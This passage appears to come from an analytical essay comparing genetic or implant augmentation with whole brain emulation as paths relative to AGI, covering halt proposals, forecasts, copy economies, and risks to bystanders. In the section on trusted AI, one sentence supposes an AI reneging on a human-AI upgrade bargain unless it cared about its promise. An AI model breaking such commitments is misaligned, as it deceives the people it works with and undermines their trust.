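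In the world of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, competition leaves uploads with almost nothing beyond what they need to keep working. Buterin also fears that this competition would eventually favour less and less conscious minds. He said that if he lived in such a world, he might get on a spacecraft and leave at close to the speed of light.

Research on uploading could also speed up AI development. Shulman points out that scientists who learned how parts of the brain work could help others build AI before anyone had emulated a particular person. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry about implants, because a partial understanding of how the brain stores beliefs might be enough to inspire AI researchers.

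### Helping before AI pulls ahead

Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to develop augmentation. They don't expect augmented people to compete with superintelligence, but smarter people might find a safe way to build it, or a way to avoid needing it. Augmented people would have to do this before AI surpassed them, but they wouldn't need to keep pace with it for ever.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* says that the problem of aligning AI doesn't look unsolvable, but that people at today's level of intelligence can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. Researchers could ask an AI system for the answer, but somebody would still have to judge whether to trust it.

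The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, therefore wants governments to agree to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide. Scientists could use the time to make people smarter, perhaps by uploading them, and those people would then work on alignment. During a halt, it wouldn't matter that augmented people think far more slowly than machines might one day.

A series of LessWrong posts that began in May 2026 makes a similar case for brain-computer interfaces. Its author wants people who exceed today's most capable by three to six standard deviations in the abilities needed to prevent a catastrophe. A few exceptional people account for much of what research and politics achieve, so even one such person might negotiate a halt or make a breakthrough in alignment. The author expects the ability to acquire skills to be the easiest to improve, but complains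 that almost all current funding goes to prosthetics.

That target is very ambitious. It would mean an IQ of roughly 235 to 280, while the natural range ends near 190. With present knowledge, the strongest genetic methods might add about 50 points, which would take someone who would otherwise have scored 150 only to 200. An interface might do better, but there is no evidence for that yet.

Smaller improvements could still help with particular decisions. Shulman thinks the main benefit of enhancement would be better choices at the start, such as getting the alignment of early AGI right. He also suggests that an interface that detects lies might let American and Chinese leaders prove they were keeping to a treaty on AI.

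*HIA and X-risk part 2: Why it hurts* examines how human intelligence amplification (HIA) might also increase the danger from AI. Most simply, some of the enhanced people would go to work for AI companies. If ten did so for each one who studied alignment, they could advance AGI faster than they made it safe. This is a good reason to want the halt to come before the enhancement.

One person who shares MIRI's aims suggested starting on uploading now instead of waiting for the halt, so that trained researchers would be ready if the halt turned out to be short. For example, if the research takes 25 years and a halt lasts from 2030 to 2052, a project that begins in 2026 would finish a year before the halt ends, while one that begins in 2030 would finish three years after it ends.

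### The dates in late 2026

Forecasts suggest that developing augmentation or uploading before AGI would be hard. Around the start of 2024, the leading answer on one prediction market to why AGI might turn out well was that the world had stopped it for long enough to develop one of these technologies. But forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that uploading would come before AGI at only 1 per cent.

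AI has since advanced a great deal. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures need some caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher.

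Augmentation and uploading are unlikely to be ready that soon. On the optimistic estimates given earlier, the first adults with strong enhancements might exist in the mid-2040s, and the first human emulation in the late 2040s. Whether either could arrive before AGI depends heavily on which forecast is right.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. If they are right, the first enhanced adults would come more than ten years too late to work on alignment before it arrives. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, if AGI arrives this century. Its definition is demanding: AI must outperform the best tenth of professionals in almost every job that isn't mainly physical. If those experts are right, some enhanced adults might have a few years to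 help, even without a halt. But the institute also says that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

So on the shorter forecasts, the plan needs a halt of well over a decade. Pauses so far have been far shorter. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes stopping part of its training for two weeks.

### Building trusted AI first

If a long halt isn't possible, advanced AI might have to come before uploading. One of McCaleb's readers hoped that people would first build AI systems they could control, slow further progress, and then use those systems to work out uploading. Shulman also thinks an advanced AGI could develop whole brain emulation quickly.

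This would avoid a race that neuroscience seems likely to lose. It could also help with the hardest parts of uploading, such as predicting how a scanned neuron behaves. A fairly limited AI system might be enough for some of this work, and people might trust it more easily than a superintelligence.

But uploading could then no longer be how people made AI safe, because they would already have had to trust the AI systems that developed uploading. It would serve something closer to Buterin's goal of giving people a continuing part in a world with far more capable minds. Another of McCaleb's readers suggested a bargain in which humans upgrade the AI while they are smarter, and the AI upgrades humans once it overtakes them. Unless the AI already cared about keeping its promise, humans would have no obvious way to hold it to the deal.

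## Which route is safer for everyone else?

People who refuse both augmentation and uploading would still have to live with those who choose one. Uploading could create a large population of new minds within a few years, while augmentation would change people one at a time, so the two routes endanger bystanders in different ways.

### What copying selects for

The first volunteers for uploading may be kind and ordinary, but the later population of uploads could be very different. Hanson expected easy copying to make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Evolution changes values slowly in biological humans, because a generation takes decades and children often reject their parents' values. Uploads could be copied quickly, and each copy would start with exactly the original's values.

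Suppose two uploads are equally good at their work, but one spends less on leisure and more on copies. If her line of copies grows by 20 per cent a year and the other's by 10 per cent, hers will be nearly 80 times as large after fifty years. Hanson thought the winners would be the uploads who earned the highest long-run return on everything they paid for, including copies, training and even rest. Uploads who disliked being copied would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, as would those who made copies recklessly because they enjoyed the company.

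The winners would give up pleasures that didn't earn back their cost. Children would be a poor investment, since a trained adult copy costs much less. A copy made for a risky venture might run out of money and lose its computer, and Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who saw such a death as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

Lenders could speed up the process by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay their loans. Somebody might also use drugs or torture to change a copy's values, restarting from the same saved mind until a method worked. Hanson didn't recommend this, and suspected it would be unnecessary because people already vary enough. He also thought that members of a very large family of copies would try hard to differ from one another, as twins raised together do.

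The most numerous minds might care little for leisure, childhood or safety, and might not see why anyone else should have them. None of this would make uploads hate unenhanced people, but unenhanced people would then have to rely more on the law and less on sympathy.

### An army of one person

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that superorganisms, groups of related copies who are willing to die for shared aims, would outcompete other uploads. Their advantage comes from deleting copies freely. An employer could save an upload when she is rested and concentrating well, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Members of a superorganism would agree to be replaced this way, whereas an upload who cared mainly about herself would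 try to escape. If wages barely covered the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

The same method could produce reliable loyalty. A ruler could test an upload in staged situations, inspect her software and, if she passed, run millions of copies of her. Each would work only briefly before a fresh copy replaced her, so none would have time to change her mind. Shulman imagines an army, a bureaucracy and a police force staffed this way, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but the copies would refuse only if the original would have.

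Shulman says the result could be "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism", but that the same copies could enforce a liberal constitution or an arms treaty. Two governments that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams. To keep the inspectors from taking military secrets home, the governments could limit them to short public messages and regularly restore them to an earlier saved state.

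His example of war is more worrying for bystanders. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Those losses would horrify ordinary people. A superorganism might accept them because it could rebuild its computers and restore its members from backups, but unenhanced people in the same country would have no backups.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Teams and firms often achieve a good deal of loyalty, but nations achieve much less. Copies who do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept restarting from the same saved mind would therefore innovate less. Hanson thought that property and contracts could provide most of the gains from cooperation without special devotion.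 For instance, an upload could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its computer. He expected groups of loyal copies to be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but saw no reason for them to take over the world.

This is a good answer to the claim that superorganisms would win in the market. It is less reassuring about dictators, who might gladly give up some innovation for a police force that never disobeyed.

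A shortage of hardware would prevent this for a long time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that all the AI processors likely to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 uploads. Running one upload for every resident of a country of ten million would take 2,000 times as many processors. AI systems need far less hardware, so a ruler who wanted obedient police would probably use AI first.

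### Brain-like AI on the way to an upload

Shulman pointed out that even unfinished research on uploading could speed up AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that this research might produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person, before it produces uploads. Researchers might work out how the cortex learns long before they understand what makes people feel sympathy or guilt. AI developers could immediately use what was known about the cortex to build a system with a human-like ability to learn but no human values.

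Investors are already interested in brain research for AI. Flourish, an AI startup, has reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026). One of its neuroscientists has said that the company wants to collect data to help discover the brain's core algorithm.

People disagree about how much uploading research would add to this. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg thought such research might not help AI research much, because people could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. Their argument would be stronger if copying alone were practical. Researchers filled gaps in the fly and zebrafish models by training neural networks, and doing the same with a human model could produce something capable that was only partly human.

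In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supports mapping the brain's wiring, although he hopes people will reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner. He thinks the maps would reveal more about the sources of human drives, such as compassion, than about how the cortex learns. Understanding those drives might help people build AI that cares about humans.

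*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. That seems plausible while AI companies are making fast progress without brain scans. Emulation research would be more dangerous during a worldwide halt to AI development, because partial knowledge of the brain could give developers a new way around the ban. This is a problem for supporters of uploading, who would need a long halt to finish an upload before AGI.

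### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom pointed out that uploads would probably build advanced AI themselves, so a world that got uploads first would have to survive two transitions. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon similarly describes emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe AI.

If *u* is the risk of catastrophe from uploads, and *a* is the risk from AI once uploads exist, the total risk is

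1 − (1 − u)(1 − a)

Suppose, using invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk. Developing uploads first carries a 10 per cent risk, but their help halves the later risk from AI to 15 per cent. The combined risk is 23.5 per cent, so developing uploads first is safer. If their help reduces the risk from AI only to 25 per cent, the combined risk is 32.5 per cent and going straight to AI is safer.

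A project to build uploads might also fail and produce brain-like AI instead. Suppose that this would carry a 40 per cent risk, and that the project has a probability *q* of reaching uploads first. In the more favourable case, the risk is

0.235q + 0.40(1 − q)

This is below 30 per cent only if *q* is above about 61 per cent, so people who agree that uploads would be safer than AI can still disagree about whether to start the research.

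### Would it be safer to have uploads sooner?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order of discoveries. They think earlier uploads would be safer in general, because slower processors would make the effects more gradual. For example, at the 40,000 dollars an hour estimated above for each upload, a company that spends a million dollars an hour can run 25. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper before the first upload, the same company can start with 25,000.

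They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more uploads at the start, which might make it harder for a single person's copies to fill most of the jobs.

The safety of uploading depends heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time, but destabilising if computing time were easy to steal. If each upload needed 20,000 processors, a thief would have to take over a data centre to run one. If one home computer were enough, a criminal with a million hacked computers could run a million copies. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour publishing the research and software openly, but say that this could make matters worse if computers can't be made secure.

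Their argument for speed is about when the finished technology arrives. Faster research would also bring forward the partial discoveries that worried Bostrom, so it doesn't follow that everyone should rush.

### Uploads as the first superhuman minds

The best argument for uploads is that they would begin as people. Byrnes says that with an upload, "we kinda know what we're getting". Bostrom listed possible advantages of uploads over AI, including human motives, abilities that are easier to understand, and a slower rise to superhuman intelligence. Researchers could keep the first upload off the internet, run her at human speed, and study how she reacted to temptation. If she began to change for the worse, they could stop and return to a backup. Shulman describes how superorganisms might go wrong, then suggests choosing benevolent people for the first emulations and testing them carefully.

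Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* suggests that uploads might benefit bystanders by thinking fast enough to deal with threats that people are struggling with, such as nuclear weapons and global warming. The article also cautions that if uploads lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson imagined in *The Age of Em*, a few large bombs could kill them all.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes that uploads would be trustworthy. Small chemical differences can change how people think and feel, so an upload whose synapses changed by slightly wrong rules might gradually become somebody else, or even be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy of a decent person would face temptations that no human has faced, such as being able to make a million loyal copies of herself. AI systems are also easier for developers to inspect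 and retrain than people are.

The first of these objections is a reason to test uploads, but testing could take years because some changes would appear only slowly. The last is harder to answer, because researchers can check how an upload behaves when she has little power, but that is weak evidence of how she would behave with a great deal. If uploads are conscious, the tests would also be experiments on people, and deleting uploads that fail might be killing them.

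At first, bystanders would at least have time to react. According to the same analysis, early uploads would probably run at no more than about five times human speed. But their owners would decide whether to keep them that slow, and would gain by speeding them up.

### Slower change in living people

An augmented person can't be copied. However clever she becomes, she has one body and needs sleep. If she wanted an army, she would have to persuade other people to join it. Police could arrest her, and she would eventually grow old unless medicine prevented it.

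Change would also be slower, because embryo selection would take about twenty years to produce its first adults. Schools, courts and voters would have time to adjust. Most of the expected gains would leave people within the natural human range, and everyone already lives with cleverer neighbours.

Slowness doesn't guarantee that people would discover mistakes in time, though. Suppose a clinic creates 1,000 edited children in the first year, and the yearly number doubles every two years. By the end of the year in which the first thousand turn 20, there will be about 3.5 million edited people. If the edits cause an illness that begins at 30, there could be more than 100 million before doctors recognise it. If the edits are heritable, these people could also pass them to their children.

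### Castes and yesterday's children

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the biologist Lee Silver imagined a future America in which a genetically enhanced tenth of the population controls the economy and eventually becomes a separate species. Such a caste would depend on its members marrying each other, as well as on technology.

Suppose that embryo selection adds 6 IQ points in each generation, and that children otherwise inherit the average of their parents' genetic advantages. If enhanced families marry only each other, they will be 30 points ahead after five generations. If each enhanced person marries somebody unenhanced, an advantage of A points in one generation becomes

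A / 2 + 6

points in the next. After five generations the advantage is less than 12 points, and it never goes above 12. Real families would fall somewhere in between, since people already tend to marry others with a similar education. Much stronger methods could create a large gap in a single generation, before marriage had any chance to reduce it. Public funding would help to prevent a caste, but people who objected to the treatment would still be left out.

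Rapid progress could also harm the enhanced. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes an "enhanced rat race" in which each group of enhanced people risks losing important social goods to the next. *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) applies this to gene editing. Editing isn't good enough for enhancement yet, so anyone who thinks the debate about using it that way is worthwhile must expect the technology to improve quickly. But if it does, each year's edits will soon be out of date, and the edited children can't exchange them for newer ones. If the edits improved by one IQ point a year, a 35-year-old worker would compete with 25-year-olds who had a 10-point advantage.

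Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that rapid progress is speculation, although it accepts that Sparrow doesn't claim such progress is likely. *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?* (Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2019) questions whether obsolescence would follow even if the edits kept improving.

The doubters have some historical support. During much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores in rich countries rose by about 3 points a decade, so children outscored their parents at the same age by about 9 points. Employers didn't generally discard older workers, partly because those workers had experience and seniority. But psychologists doubt that underlying ability rose as much as the scores did, and Sparrow's race could be three times as fast.

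If Sparrow is right, Silver's caste would be less stable than it looks, because each enhanced elite would soon face younger rivals with newer edits. Wealthy parents could still buy those edits for their own children, so the same families might remain the elite. Unenhanced people would fall behind every enhanced generation.

### Pressure and control

People who declined augmentation might be penalized for it. The US Air Force has given pilots stimulants on long missions. Under its consent form, taking them was voluntary, but a commander could find a pilot who refused unfit to fly the mission. Similarly, if a brain implant made operations safer, a hospital could find surgeons who refused it unfit to operate. Patients would benefit and might support the policy, but it would harm surgeons who didn't want brain surgery.

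BCIs pose a more direct danger because police could force a dissident to use the lie-detecting interface that Shulman proposed for checking treaties. Current speech implants mostly read attempts to speak, which a dissident could refuse to make. In 2025, however, a team led by Stanford researchers decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The team also tested a mental password meant to stop the device from reading private thoughts by accident, but whoever controls the device could bypass it.

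Devices that write to the brain could be worse, because an employer or government might try to change what people want. There is no evidence that anyone can do this precisely. But whoever supplied the software for an augmented elite could have power over everyone the elite governed.

Legal protection is possible. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the data drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. A dictatorship could ignore such rules, but it would have to operate on people one by one, which is harder than copying an obedient upload.

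### Would greater intelligence bring better values?

In a 2008 paper, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous unless people's morals improved too. It is much easier to kill many people than to save them, and as knowledge spreads, more people become able to do it. The expected number of people both able and willing to cause a catastrophe is

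N × f

where N is the number who are able and f is the fraction of them who are willing. Suppose that 10,000 people could make a deadly virus and one person in 100,000 would want to. The expected number is 0.1. If enhancement raises N to ten million, the expected number is 100. Enhancement would have to make people a thousand times less likely to want mass murder just to keep the danger where it was.

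The philosopher John Harris replied that cleverer people would also be better at foreseeing harm and inventing defences. He distrusted Persson and Savulescu's proposal to improve morality by biomedical means because he thought it could take away people's freedom to do wrong. Defences matter, and the calculation leaves them out, but they may need to stop every attack to keep people safe.

There is some evidence that intelligence makes people more cooperative. In experiments published in 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted volunteers by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. The higher-scoring groups usually learned to cooperate much more. However, each player could punish a partner who cheated, so they may have cooperated more out of foresight than kindness. The result is therefore weak evidence of how clever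 people would treat bystanders who couldn't retaliate.

Intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. A psychologist who tested the leading Nazi defendants at Nuremberg found an average IQ of about 128. Uploading offers more control over character than augmentation does, because its organisers could choose a person known to be kind and copy her exactly, though they could just as easily choose someone obedient.

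### An exam and a vaccine

Buchanan thinks debates about enhancement focus too much on competition. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he argued that enhancements could make people more productive, as literacy and vaccination did, and that everyone could benefit. Some enhancements, like literacy, would also become more useful as more people had them. Governments would then have an economic reason to make them widely available.

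Unenhanced people may gain or lose, depending on what enhanced people do with their abilities. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places at a medical school, and each has a 10 per cent chance. Then 100 applicants enhance themselves and raise their chances to 40 per cent. They get 40 places, and the other 900 people compete for the remaining 60, so their chances fall to 6.7 per cent. The 30 extra places that the enhanced applicants get all come from the unenhanced. If everyone took the enhancement, they would all be back at 10 per cent, despite having paid for the treatment.

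Now suppose that enhanced researchers invent a vaccine for a disease that kills one person in 1,000 each year. If the vaccine prevents 90 per cent of the deaths, a vaccinated person's risk of dying from the disease over 40 years falls from 3.9 to 0.4 per cent, without reducing anyone else's protection.

An unenhanced applicant who gets the vaccine therefore has about a 3.3 percentage point lower chance of a place and a 3.5 point lower risk of dying from the disease. Most people would accept that exchange. Enhanced doctors may also treat their patients better, so admission isn't purely positional.

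The benefits might not reach everyone quickly. From 1996, combination drugs for HIV sharply reduced deaths in rich countries, but they typically cost over $10,000 a year. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a version for about $350 a year. Buchanan and his colleagues proposed an international institution to spread valuable inventions faster.

Enhancement could also become hard to refuse, as cars did in Kaczynski's example. If most workers were augmented, employers might design jobs that unenhanced people couldn't do. Buchanan and three other philosophers made a similar point about literacy in *From Chance to Choice* (2000).

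Uploads could produce more inventions than augmented people, because one gifted researcher could be copied a thousand times. They could also take more places and bid up more prices. But if AI systems already made most discoveries, neither uploading nor augmentation would add many inventions, such as vaccines, and unenhanced people would still face the competition for places.

### The two routes compared

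| | Augmentation | Uploading | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Decades for genetic methods, perhaps faster for devices | Slow until the first upload, then as fast as factories can build computers | Whether early uploads would be expensive enough to make the change gradual |
| Reversibility | Some devices can be switched off; inherited edits are hard to undo | One upload can return to a backup; a large population can't easily be undone | Whether deleting a copy is killing a person |
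| Concentration of power | A wealthy caste, or whoever controls the implants | Possibly one person with millions of loyal copies | Whether superorganisms would beat ordinary contracts and firms |
| Risk to values | Greater ability without better morals | Selection for profitable values, or errors in the copy | Whether intelligence improves values, and whether uploads are safer than designed AI |
| Effect on bystanders | Inventions, with pressure to keep up | Possibly many more inventions, with much stronger competition | How much either adds once AI is advanced, and whether uploading research speeds up dangerous AI |

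The most contested entries are those on whether uploading might concentrate power and put values at risk, because there are no uploads to study. The least contested is that augmentation would be slower, at least with genetic methods. For bystanders, modest augmentation looks safer than uploading, largely because it would change so little. That advantage would shrink if implants gave people abilities far beyond the human range, or if many augmented people could link their minds and act as one.
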